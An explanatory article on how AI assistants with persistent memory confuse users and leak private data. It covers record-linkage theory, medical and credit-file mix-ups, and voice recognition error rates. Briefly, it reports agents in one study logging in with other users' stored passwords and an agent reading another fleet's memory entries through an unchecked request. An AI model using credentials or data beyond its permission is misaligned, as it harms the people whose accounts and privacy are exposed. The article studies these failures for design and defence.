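# Cross-user confusion and privacy leakage in AI assistants with persistent memory

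## What assistants remember and how they mix people up

Persistent memory is information that an AI assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now keep facts about their users, like a person's job, diet, unfinished project or manager's name. This saves people from repeating themselves in every chat, but it also creates a new source of error, because the software has to track which person each fact belongs to. When it gets this wrong, one user may see another's private details or receive advice suited to someone else.

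A single remembered fact can involve several people. The requester is the person the assistant is currently serving. The owner of a memory is the person whose session produced it and who has the right to use it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the requester is not the owner and the memory is a password. The data subject is the person the fact is about, who may be neither the requester nor the owner. For example, if a woman tells an assistant about her mother's heart condition, she owns the memory and her mother is the data subject. Services for businesses also have tenants, which are customer organisations whose data must be kept separate from other customers' data.

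### Text outside the model

The large language model that produces an assistant's replies does not change when somebody chats with it. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, suspected that the opposite belief was among the most common misconceptions about these tools. (Companies may use chats to train later models, but that is a separate process.)

Within one conversation, the model seems to remember because it rereads the conversation at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that each request carries the full history. The one exception, a beta feature, keeps a conversation on the server and deletes it within an hour of its last use. Persistent memory extends the same method across conversations. The service stores text in a database or a file and adds some of it to the prompt, which is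 the text the model reads before it answers.

The model has only that text to go on, so if the words "allergic to penicillin" reach the prompt, it cannot tell on its own whether the allergy is the requester's. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent memory, adds that a designer can reason about one task at a time when an agent (an assistant that can also take actions) resets after each task, but that once the agent keeps information between tasks, cleaning up the current prompt no longer repairs an error. The error remains in the stored memory and will come back.

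### Four forms of memory

The simplest form of memory is a list of saved facts. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can type a fact into the settings or ask Gemini during a chat to save it, with examples such as "Remember that I don't own a car." Users can read, edit or delete each entry.

ChatGPT started with a similar list in April 2024 and has since moved towards a summary of past chats. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the list depended on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip, and its entries went stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads past conversations and composes a memory from them. It began rolling out a new system built on that process in June 2026. ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.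 It can show the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that these may not include everything that shaped it. A summary therefore makes it harder to trace a statement to the chat and person it came from.

Claude can search past chats. When a user asks what an earlier conversation said about a topic, the software finds the relevant parts and brings them into the new conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each search appears in the conversation as a visible step, and a search inside a project, a workspace for related chats, stays within that project. Claude also writes its own notes by topic, so one product may combine several forms of memory.

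Agents that work on a computer often keep notes and files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, starts each session with an empty context and then loads two kinds of text. The first is instruction files, which people write for themselves, their team or their organisation. The second is the agent's own notes on what it has learned, such as the command that builds a program. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first, and opens the more detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic cautions that the model treats both kinds of text as context and may not follow them strictly.

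### One allergy, five steps

Suppose Ana tells an assistant she is allergic to penicillin. Whether the assistant remembers this after the chat ends depends on the product. ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that a user shares. Claude leaves out health by default, but users can switch sensitive topics on, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude will then remember. If Ana's assistant does keep her allergy, the information passes through five steps, and it can be attached to the wrong person at each of them.

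The service first has to identify who is making a request. In practice it usually identifies an account, through a login, and assumes that whoever is typing is the account's holder. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace this to a "single-user assumption" in the design of assistants. The standard chat format has one "user" role for all human input, yet relatives, coworkers and even strangers share subscriptions. Suppose an assistant remembers that Ana is allergic to penicillin. If her brother Ben picks up her tablet and asks what to take for an infected tooth, the assistant may steer him away from penicillin. If Ana logs in with another account at work, the assistant there has no record of her allergy. In the theory of record matching, Ben's case is a false match and Ana's is a false non-match. With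 an allergy, the false non-match is more dangerous because the assistant may suggest something that could hurt Ana, while Ben misses a drug he could have taken.

Next, a language model usually writes the fact down. If Ana, who has no allergy, asks which antibiotic would suit her mother, who is allergic to penicillin, a hasty note might read "allergic to penicillin" and be stored among the facts about Ana. The account and session would be correct, but the note would describe the wrong woman. Notes about other people are a normal part of Claude's memory, which Anthropic says includes "the people and places in your work and life". Someone could still catch the mistake later if the note kept its provenance, the record of who supplied it, when and in what setting. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing memories can delete these details while leaving a summary that still scores well on tests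 of recall.

To store the note, the service has to label it with an account number, and perhaps also a tenant and a project. Some services keep a partition for each user, a separate store that other users' searches cannot reach. Others run a shared store, one database with entries from many users, and rely on labels to tell them apart. In a shared store, a correctly recorded allergy can be saved under the wrong label, or under none. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which two people ran the same application in separate sessions, using a cache (a store for quick reuse) that did not distinguish between them. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes a related fault that showed ChatGPT users other people's billing details in 2023. The label may also identify something other than a person. Claude Code files its own notes by code repository on a given machine, so two colleagues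 who share a computer account and work on the same repository will share the notes.

When a new request comes in, the service retrieves whatever stored text seems relevant. Suppose Ben has his own account but the service pools its memories. His question about antibiotics closely matches Ana's note, so the note goes into his prompt unless the software also filters by owner. This is usually called exposure, which means that another user's data has reached the text the model reads, whether or not the model uses it.

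Finally, the model uses the note, and it can misapply even a correct one. If Ana is again the one allergic to penicillin and asks about her son's ear infection, the assistant may find her allergy and rule out penicillin for him. The effects can extend beyond the chat, because ChatGPT may include remembered details, such as dietary preferences, in its web searches. They can also feed back into memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent's reply presupposes some attribute of the user, the user answers in those terms, and the answer strengthens the stored profile. If Ana doesn't notice that the assistant has attributed her allergy to her son, her next message may reinforce the mistake.

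Ding and colleagues divide the life of a memory more finely, into ten stages that also cover updating, forgetting, auditing and undoing. Their scheme has no separate stage for identifying the speaker, although all later steps depend on it. The 435 works they coded focus more on accumulating and retrieving memories than on governing or removing them.

### The kinds of mix-up

In a wrong-user mix-up, the assistant gives one person a memory that belongs to someone else. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that loads one customer's account balance and then mentions it to the next customer. Mix-ups can also happen within a single account. Chen and colleagues found studies of homes, care settings and shared cars in which an assistant attached one person's history to another person using the same device.

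When the data subject is wrong, the requester and owner are the same person, but the assistant attributes the fact to the wrong person, as when it files the mother's allergy as Ana's. An access check will not catch this error, because Ana has every right to read her own memories. The data subject is also unlikely to catch it, because someone who has never used the assistant has no settings page on which to find the note. Such people are not rare in the literature. Chen and colleagues coded 123 roles for people other than the main user, and 23 of these belonged to people involved only indirectly, through someone else's data, a nearby microphone or camera, or what the assistant said or did.

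An assistant can also use a memory about the right person in the wrong context. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the town he lives in. ChatGPT explained that the sign fitted the photo and that he had mentioned the town before. The sign was harmless, but he also had to rerun a test of whether a model could guess a photograph's location, because his earlier chats had already revealed where he was. In both cases, memories were used outside their scope, meaning the users, tasks and period for which they are valid or may be used.

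The remaining kind is wrong permission, where the system correctly identifies who is asking and whose data it holds but applies the wrong rule. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a memory service that sorted each tenant's agents into groups, called fleets, and gave each agent a trust level. Reading another fleet's entries required level 2, but an agent at level 1 got one by requesting it by its identifier. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the code that handled the request checked only the tenant. The gap was closed on 31 May 2026, and all 36 repeat attempts failed.

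These kinds overlap, and it is not always obvious which flows of information are wrong. Many researchers judge this by contextual integrity, the idea that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. So and colleagues credit the concept to Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 work. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), which examines an agent that several people may share, offers a good test case. A student in a laboratory asks the agent to remember that they will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. Later, another student asks it who is free on Friday. Revealing the absence fits the norms of a shared calendar, and the colleague needs to know about it, but revealing the reason does not fit those norms. A rule that blocked all memories from crossing between users would have hidden both the absence and the reason,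 while one that treated the laboratory as a single user would have revealed both.

### Seeing another person's data, and getting a wrong answer from it

An assistant can show a requester someone else's data or give a wrong answer because of that data, and either can happen without the other. So et al. separate three events: another user's password reaches the prompt, the agent logs in with it, and something changes in the other user's account. In their experiments, agents that searched a pool of many users' logins were constantly exposed to other people's passwords but rarely used them, so counting exposures alone would have made these agents look far more harmful than they were.

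An assistant can also mix up users in a way that gives a wrong answer but reveals nothing private. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a hospital database for several users. One user asks how many patients there were "last year" and gets the right answer, 0. Another asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and saves that definition in its shared memory. When a third user asks the question without defining "last year", the agent wrongly answers 2. The third user sees no one else's data and no sign that the agent has interpreted the question differently, so a test that looked only for leaked secrets would miss the error. Yang and colleagues use the term "cross-user contamination" for cases like this, where one user's harmless convention or fact makes the agent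 wrong for another.

Nobody in the hospital example meant any harm, and most mix-ups like it don't require an attacker. Stealing memories is a different problem, as is poisoning them with planted instructions, an attack Microsoft guards against in its own assistant.

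## Deciding whether two records belong to one person

Entity resolution, or record linkage, means deciding which records refer to the same person or thing. Statisticians were studying its two kinds of error, false matches and false non-matches, decades before anyone built an AI assistant. Census offices need record linkage to count everybody once, and hospitals need it to find a patient's earlier chart. It is difficult when records contain names, dates and addresses but no shared identification number. An assistant's software has a similar problem when it must decide whether a stored profile belongs to the person starting a chat.

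### Births and marriages in British Columbia

In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues describe using a computer to match 34,138 births in British Columbia with 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955. They wanted to follow hereditary disease through families. Both sets of records had surnames, initials and birthplaces, and sometimes ages, but no number identifying the family. In about a tenth of the genuine pairs they studied closely, at least one of the six main details disagreed, sometimes because of a misspelling, so a rule requiring perfect agreement would have missed those pairs.

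Newcombe and his colleagues had the computer add up a score for each pair of records. Agreements raised the score, rare ones by more, and disagreements lowered it. If both records list the husband's birthplace as British Columbia, that is weak evidence that he is the same man, because so many husbands there were born locally. If both list a husband from Switzerland and a wife from New Zealand, they very probably describe the same couple.

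The method found an estimated 98.3% of the true matches it could have found, a measure called recall. An estimated 0.7% of the links it made were spurious, so its precision, the share of its links that were correct, was about 99.3%. Neither number means much alone, since software that linked every record to every other record would have perfect recall.

To save time, the computer compared a birth only with marriages whose two surnames had the same phonetic codes, a shortcut now known as blocking. The method missed roughly 1.7% of links, and 1.6 percentage points of that came from misspellings that changed a code, because the computer never compared or scored those records. Many assistants have a similar limitation. A service that looks for memories only under the current account will never compare Ana's work profile with her home profile, however alike they are.

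### Match weights

Fellegi and Sunter, in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), turned this approach into a general theory. They start by comparing two records field by field and noting the pattern of agreements and disagreements. Two probabilities then describe how informative the pattern is:

- m is the probability of seeing it when both records belong to the same person.
- u is the probability of seeing it when they belong to different people.

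Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a widely used open-source program, explains that for a single field, m mostly reflects the quality of the data and u reflects coincidence. Two records of one person might show the same date of birth 98% of the time, with typing errors accounting for the rest. In a group whose ages are spread evenly over 30 years, two strangers would share a date of birth only about once in 10,000 comparisons, but they would have the same sex about half the time. A matching date of birth is therefore strong evidence that two records belong to one person, while a matching sex is weak evidence, even if both fields are almost free of errors.

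The likelihood ratio, m/u, is how many times more likely the pattern is if the records belong to one person than if they belong to two. Its logarithm, log₂(m/u), is the match weight. A weight of zero leaves the odds of a match unchanged, and each additional point doubles them. When the records disagree on a field, the ratio becomes (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally below 1 and so gives a negative weight.

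An average value of u can mislead because some names are much more common than others. In *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review of the field, Binette and Steorts (2020) note that two records agreeing on "Xander" are more likely to match than two agreeing on "John". An assistant that gave every shared first name the same weight would confuse different people named John more often than different people named Xander.

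### Two thresholds and a zone between them

Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. The software links two records if their score is above the upper threshold, and treats them as belonging to different people if it is below the lower one. A pair that scores in between is a "possible link", which a human reviewer checks. An organisation sets the thresholds by deciding how often it will tolerate linking two people's records and how often it will tolerate separating records that belong to one person.

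Fellegi and Sunter proved that, among all rules that respect both limits, theirs leaves the fewest pairs undecided. Their rule ranks every possible pattern by m/u, from highest to lowest, and links pairs from the top of the list. Linking a pattern adds both true and false matches, and the patterns with the highest ratios add the most true matches for each false one. A rule that skips a high pattern in favour of a lower one therefore finds fewer true matches within the same limit on false ones. The same reasoning applies to non-links, starting from the bottom of the list. Undecided pairs went to manual review, which was expensive, so it made sense to leave as few as possible.

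Fellegi and Sunter's theorem assumes that m and u are known for every complete pattern, which is rarely realistic. Ten yes-or-no fields produce 1,024 patterns. To make the calculation manageable, they also assumed that fields are independent among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. Within either group, for instance, an error in the name should not make an error in the address more likely. The software can then estimate each field separately and add the weights. This is how the theorem is usually applied, though it does not require independence.

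Real records often violate the assumption that fields agree or disagree independently. Twins share a surname, an address and a date of birth because of one fact about their family. Someone who changes jobs may get a new employer, email address and laptop on the same day. Adding a separate weight for each field counts such facts several times. Fellegi and Sunter thought that linkage would still work well if the records contained enough identifying information. A 2019 comparison by Xu and colleagues, which Binette and Steorts describe, broadly supports them. Modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart and made little difference when they were good at it. The dependence is therefore more likely to matter for an assistant that has only a first name and a device to go on.

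Binette and Steorts also report that the error rates people calculate from the model often don't hold in practice. For the 1990 US census, staff set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. Many still use the theory, including the British Ministry of Justice, which connects people's records across courts, prisons and probation, according to its *Splink Master Record*. Matching there is usually automatic, but in some cases staff see a list of possible matches and make the final decision. They can also record a manual override to stop a mistake from recurring. Their judgments aren't a perfect standard either, since different reviewers label the same data differently.

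### The same evidence in a crowd and in a household

Suppose an assistant has a profile of Ana, and someone who has not logged in starts a chat. This person has the same first name as the profile and is using the same device, but mentions a different employer. The probabilities below are made up for illustration. For employer, agreement has an m of 0.90 and a u of 0.05. Because the employers differ, the table shows the probabilities of disagreement, which are 0.10 and 0.95.

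| Field | Observation | If it is Ana | If it is someone else | Ratio | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.57 |
| Device | agrees | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.2 | +1.68 |
| Employer | disagrees | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.105 | −3.25 |
| Total | | | | 32 | +5.00 |

The evidence is 32 times more likely if the requester is Ana than if the requester is someone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the requester is Ana equal this likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before seeing the evidence, which reflect the base rate. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 in favour of Ana only if she was as likely as not to be the requester before the evidence was considered.

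If the requester could equally well be any of 1,000 people, the odds that it is Ana start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 32 gives 32 to 999, a probability of about 3%. The probability is low because other people could produce the same pattern. Each of the other 999 has a chance of 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24%, of showing it, so about two or three of them would be expected to. Ana would show it less than 8% of the time, mostly because she would be unlikely to give the wrong employer.

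In a household of four, the odds start at 1 to 3 and rise to 32 to 3, a probability of about 91%. Only the number of people who might be holding the tablet has changed from the previous case.

Even 91% is probably too high, because it relies on the table's assumption that a stranger has a 25% chance of using Ana's device. If everyone in the household uses the family tablet as often as she does, the device doesn't help identify who is asking. Its ratio falls to 1, the total falls from 32 to 10, and the probability drops to about 77%. Fellegi and Sunter allowed weights from one linkage to be reused in another only if the records came from the same populations and were produced in the same way. Weights that work across a whole customer base can therefore be badly wrong within a family.

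### When to link and when to ask

The probability that two records match isn't enough to decide what the assistant should do, because wrongly merging them can have very different consequences from wrongly keeping them apart. *A Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (Tepping, 1968) proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected loss.

Let p be the probability that the requester is Ana, C_FM the cost of a false match and C_FN the cost of a false non-match. Linking the requester to the profile does harm only if she is not Ana, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FM. Keeping them apart does harm only if she is, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Linking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FM is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

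p > C_FM / (C_FM + C_FN)

Suppose the profile contains a diagnosis, and revealing it to the wrong person would be 50 times as bad as failing to recognise Ana. The threshold is then 50/51, or 98%, so the 91% probability from the household example is too low to link the records. If the profile holds only hotel preferences, and revealing them would be 5 times as bad as failing to recognise her, the threshold is 5/6, or 83%, and the assistant may link the records.

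A third option is to ask a question, which also carries a small loss. If a false non-match is a loss of 1 unit, linking the diagnosis at 91% has an expected loss of about 4.3 units and keeping the records apart has an expected loss of about 0.9, so a quick question is worthwhile if it causes a loss of less than 0.9. Linking the hotel preferences has an expected loss of only about 0.4 units, and a question might annoy Ana more than the occasional mistake would.

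Tepping tried his method on magazine subscriptions. A publisher's staff estimated that a false link cost $6.01 and a missed match $2.59. If the publisher could only link two records or keep them separate, the best rule would have been to link them when the probability of a match was above about 70%. But it could also investigate, so the best rule was to link above 92%, keep the records separate below 19%, and investigate in between, provisionally treating them as a match if the probability was above 64%. On a sample of about 10,000 orders, Tepping estimated that this rule would cut the cost of errors and checking from about $1,800 under the existing intuitive rules to $950. The estimate relied on staff's judgments of which records really matched and on the publisher's tentative costs.

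Failing to use a record can also be the worse mistake, as with Ana's penicillin allergy. If missing the allergy is 20 times as bad as giving someone else a needless warning, the threshold for giving the warning is a match probability of 1/21, or about 5%. A single threshold for a whole profile would therefore be a poor design, since the same 91% probability can be too low for revealing a diagnosis but far more than enough for an allergy warning.

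An assistant has an advantage over a census office because the person is usually present and can answer questions. It is safer to ask "Do you have any drug allergies?", which reveals nothing, than "Are you the Ana who is allergic to penicillin?", which would tell a stranger about Ana's allergy.

### How errors grow

A tiny error rate can produce many errors when software makes many comparisons. A service that looks for duplicates by comparing every pair of profiles makes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons if it has 1,000 profiles. If it wrongly links one in 10,000 pairs of different people, it will make about 50 false links. With 10,000 profiles, it makes nearly 50 million comparisons and about 5,000 false links.

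Precision falls as the number of profiles grows. Suppose one in ten profiles has a genuine duplicate, and the software finds 95% of them. Among 1,000 profiles, it makes 95 correct links and about 50 false ones, for a precision of 66%. Among 10,000, it makes 950 correct links and about 5,000 false ones, for a precision of 16%. The software and its 95% recall are the same in both cases, so a test on a small set of profiles can greatly overstate its precision on a larger one.

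Checking one new user's profile against a store is safer than comparing every profile with every other, but spurious links still increase as the store grows, only more slowly. Newcombe and colleagues expected the number of spurious links to grow in direct proportion to the number of marriages they compared each birth with. For larger populations, they suggested adding more details, such as a few letters of each spouse's first names and city of birth. An assistant company could do the same, but the added details would also be personal data.

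If record A belongs to the same person as B, and B to the same person as C, then A and C must also belong to that person. Software often enforces this by merging every record that a chain of links connects, so one vague record can join two strangers. For example, an assistant might have a profile for "Ana Silva" on a work laptop, one for "A. Silva" on a family tablet, and one for "Andre Silva" on the same tablet. If the software links the first two because of the name and the last two because of the tablet, Ana and Andre end up with one memory, even though a direct comparison would have kept them apart. If the software had already collected ten records for each of them, a single false link would create 100 wrong pairs.

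A matching rule that is usually right about pairs can still fail badly in a large store once its links are chained. At one false link per 10,000 comparisons, comparing every pair in a store of 20,000 profiles would give each profile about two false links on average. If these fell at random, random graph theory implies that chaining would merge about four fifths of the profiles into a single "person". The calculation is only illustrative, because real errors cluster around common names and shared addresses.

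Binette and Steorts describe methods that limit such chains. Correlation clustering, for example, looks for the grouping that keeps as many links as possible inside groups and as many non-links as possible between them, so the strong evidence against joining Ana to Andre would count. Finding the best grouping is too slow for large stores, so programmers use approximations. Other researchers score whole groups of records instead of pairs, which makes a bad merger easier to notice.

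### Charts, credit files and a list of terrorists

Hospitals have long experience with both errors. An overlay is a false match in which one patient's chart contains another's data. Physicians Practice (2024) considers overlays more dangerous than incomplete records because the clinician is working from someone else's medical information. *Registration mistakes can harm patients clinically* describes a boy who shared a name with his uncle. During a check before the boy's operation, a nurse asked about a condition in his record. His mother insisted he did not have it, and the staff realised they had the uncle's chart open. In another case, someone scanned a do-not-resuscitate form into the wrong patient's record.

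A name alone is poor evidence that two hospital records belong to one person. *Matching identifiers in electronic health records* examined five healthcare organisations and found that, at each one, at least 16% of records had a first and last name shared by more than one individual. Adding another detail helps only if someone checks it. In *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another*, Green and Adelman (2016) describe a 55-year-old man who went to a new doctor, whose practice already had a patient of the same age with the same first and last name. Their birthdays differed, but a new receptionist, struggling with an unfamiliar records system, checked him in as the other man.

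A false non-match, which leaves one patient with two charts, can also be serious. Gavriel Roda and colleagues compared 1,698 hospital patients who had duplicate records with 4,388 similar patients who did not, as BMJ Group reported in February 2026. Of those with duplicates, 11% died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others. The researchers suggested that a second chart may hide allergies or medical history from doctors, which would directly parallel an assistant failing to find Ana's penicillin allergy. But the study cannot show that the duplicates caused the deaths, because it did not account for how many diagnoses patients had or how often they had sought care. People who are very ill register at more clinics, so illness may produce both the duplicate charts and the deaths.

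Most identification errors do far less damage. HealthExec's *Patient ID errors happen* reports that, of 1,752 errors assessed for harm, two ended in death, 149 required some intervention, and the great majority caused no significant harm. The average harm from a mix-up may therefore be small even though a few are catastrophic, which is another reason to set thresholds by the kind of fact at stake. Openly acknowledging that a person's identity is uncertain may even reduce errors. PSNet, a patient-safety website, mentions an unpublished analysis in which unidentified "John Doe" patients had fewer medication errors than other injured patients, possibly because staff had to do extra checks.

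Credit bureaus make the same mistakes. A mixed credit file contains the debts of two people, so a lender may turn down a careful borrower because of a namesake's unpaid loans. In the best-known case of careless matching in credit reporting, the credit bureau TransUnion began offering businesses a service in 2002 that compared customers with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

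In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. His TransUnion credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on a government watch list, and a salesman told him that the dealership would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car, and he later cancelled a trip to Mexico. Such alerts are usually wrong because far more people share a listed name than are on the list. If one customer in a million were on the list and one in 10,000 merely shared a listed name, about 99% of alerts would be false. Comparing dates of birth would have removed most of the false alerts. TransUnion treated a shared name as only a "potential match", but it sent the alert to the dealer without investigating it, leaving the decision to a salesman who took it as fact.

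Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021). The Supreme Court then overturned the award. It held that 1,853 members of the group could sue over the accuracy of their files because TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to other businesses. The remaining 6,332 could not, because their files had stayed inside the company during the period in question. The ruling concerned who may sue in a US federal court, but the distinction also matters for assistants, because a false match that stays in storage has different effects from one that reaches somebody who acts on it.

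### What an account number changes

An assistant shouldn't need this arithmetic for much of what it does. Ana logs in, the service attaches her account number to every memory, and it later retrieves only memories with that number. Tepping noted that a unique, error-free code would turn record linkage into a search problem. In Splink's terms, a perfect identifier has an m of 1 and a u of 0, meaning that it always agrees for the same person and never for two different people. Comparing first names, devices or employers as well would add no evidence.

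An account number, however, identifies an account rather than a person. Ana's separate work account puts m below 1, and Ben's use of her tablet puts u above 0. If one request in ten on Ana's tablet comes from somebody else, then with no evidence beyond her login, there is a 90% chance that she is asking, or odds of 9 to 1. Those odds are high enough for hotel preferences, which require 5 to 1, but not for the diagnosis, which requires 50 to 1.

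The number may also be missing, as when someone uses an assistant without logging in or speaks to a device in the kitchen. Software that recognises voices can help, but it also makes false matches and false non-matches. The number may also get lost after a correct login, for example when a program condenses several people's notes into one summary and drops the labels. Entity resolution can then help estimate whose note it was, but keeping the label is far more reliable.

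Finally, the software may have a record of who owns a note and ignore it. For example, it may search a shared store without filtering by owner and give Ana's note to Ben's assistant. The note may have a very high similarity score, but that score measures whether the note and the question are about the same topic. It is not a match probability, and raising the similarity threshold does not make the note any more likely to be Ben's. Better statistics would not fix this error, because the service already has the owner on record and only has to check it.

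## Telling who is speaking: logins, shared accounts and voices

A login shows only that someone entered the right password on the device, perhaps weeks ago. Many everyday habits violate the assumption that only one person uses each account.

A couple who share a login are both entitled to use it, but the assistant stores what it remembers about them in one profile. If Ana is vegetarian and her husband loves steak, the assistant may suggest the wrong dinner to each of them, or keep rewriting the same entry as they contradict each other. It can't use the account number to tell their notes apart because every note has the same one.

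A friend who borrows Ana's phone for five minutes causes a shorter mix-up, but its effects can last. The assistant may save the friend's question about a pregnancy test as a memory about Ana, who may later come across something her friend wanted to keep private. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use the name on the account when it seems relevant, so it could call the friend Ana. On a family tablet, these mix-ups can happen every day, and some of the users are children. At work, a dozen receptionists on different shifts may share one account. They might want the assistant to remember how the office books couriers, but not which of them asked about sick leave.

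### From a voice to a profile

Telling users apart is even harder for a household assistant, because anyone in the room can talk to it without logging in. Many of these assistants therefore try to recognise voices, and some recognise faces too.

*HyVox* (Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that recognises speakers on battery-powered devices. To enrol, a person speaks for about a minute. A neural network turns each three-second stretch of speech into a list of 32 numbers. It has learned to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person. The device averages these lists into a template. When somebody later makes a request, the device converts their speech in the same way and scores its similarity to each template. If the best score reaches a threshold, the device accepts that match. Otherwise it treats the person as a guest.

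Commercial assistants work similarly. People can enrol with Alexa by reciting set phrases or just by talking to it, and Amazon keeps a model of each voice in the cloud, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Amazon's visual ID uses a numeric description of a face instead. Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match* explains that Google Assistant treats a request as a guest's if the voice matches no stored model.

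Two numbers describe how often such a system is wrong. The false match rate (FMR) is the probability that it matches samples from two different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the probability that it fails to match two samples from the same person. Raising the threshold for a match lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the value at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At an equal error rate of 5%, the system accepts one impostor in 20 and rejects one genuine user in 20.

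### More profiles, more false matches

Suppose a guest speaks in a home where four people have enrolled, and the false match rate is 1%. Each comparison has a 99% chance of correctly finding no match. The chance that all four do so is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, which leaves a 3.9% chance that the guest matches somebody. For N enrolled people, the probability is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With 20 people enrolled, it rises to 18%. The formula assumes that errors in different comparisons are independent, which is probably not quite true of voices.

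Addy and colleagues tested their system on 20 simulated households built from recordings of people reading aloud. The equal error rate for telling guests from members was 5.5% with two members enrolled and 13.2% with 20. With the threshold still set for two members, the system mistook 32.1% of guests for members in households of 20. Applied to the 5.5% rate, the formula gives about 43%. This is probably too high because a guest who sounds like one member often sounds like several, so the false matches are concentrated among the same guests. To admit fewer guests, the system uses a stricter threshold for larger households, but this also turns away more genuine members.

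The system was better at telling members apart than at detecting guests. It picked the right member 99.6% of the time in households of two and 94.9% in households of 20. A member's own template is in the list and usually scores highest, whereas a guest has no template there to outscore the wrong ones.

These results came from favourable recordings of people reading aloud. The equal error rate with 20 people enrolled was about 36% in a test that used interviews with varying background noise, much less speech for enrolment and only three seconds of speech to judge. A hurried request over a running tap may be closer to the interview test.

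### Relatives, children and accents

Family members, the people most likely to share a smart speaker, are also among the hardest to tell apart by voice. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, tested three speaker recognition systems on recordings of celebrities and their relatives. The best had an equal error rate of 5.26% when the other voice belonged to an unrelated person and 9.83% when it belonged to a family member. Same-sex siblings were harder to tell apart than a brother and sister. Identical twins are even harder. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) cites a study in which the error rate on short recordings was 2.8% for speakers in general and 10.5% for twins.

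An overall error rate can hide this problem. Only 3.4% of the different-speaker comparisons in Mishra and Kinnunen's test were between relatives, so the best system's overall error rate, 5.41%, was almost the same as its rate for unrelated people. In a family home, most comparisons may be between relatives.

Speaker verification systems make more errors with children than with adults because most learn from adult speech. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, found that one system had an equal error rate of 0.8% on adults but 30.65% on kindergartners, where guessing would give 50%. Further training on children's speech cut the kindergartners' rate to 8.9% but raised the adults' rate to 7.01%. The researchers then combined the two versions, using a classifier that estimates whether a voice belongs to a child or an adult and gives more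 weight to the corresponding version. The combined system kept the kindergartners' rate at 8.9% and lowered the adults' rate to 1.89%.

Children's voices also change as they grow. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of eight children made every year from first to fourth grade. With the best method, error rates were roughly 8% to 20% when both recordings came from the same grade, and 17% to 33% when they came from different grades. Eight children are too few for precise estimates, but a voice profile that worked last year may not work now.

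Amazon updates its voice models over time, and Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* explains how people can record their voices again. If an assistant confuses two sisters, automatic updating could add one girl's speech to the other's model and make them harder to distinguish.

There is less evidence on accents. Addy and colleagues gave everyone in each simulated household the same accent, which is realistic for many families and prevents the system from easily telling them apart by accent. But an average over all the households cannot show whether the system makes more errors with some accents than others.

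### The US government's limits

NIST, the US standards institute, wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for logging in to government services. They require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. An earlier draft had tightened the limit from 1 in 1,000, Biometric Update reported. With six people enrolled, a guest would have about a 0.06% chance of matching one of them at the new limit.

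NIST recommends but does not require a false non-match rate below 5%, which is 500 times the limit for false matches. It reasons that someone wrongly rejected can often try again or log in another way. As in record linkage, the limits depend on how much harm each kind of error does, and here a false match is far worse.

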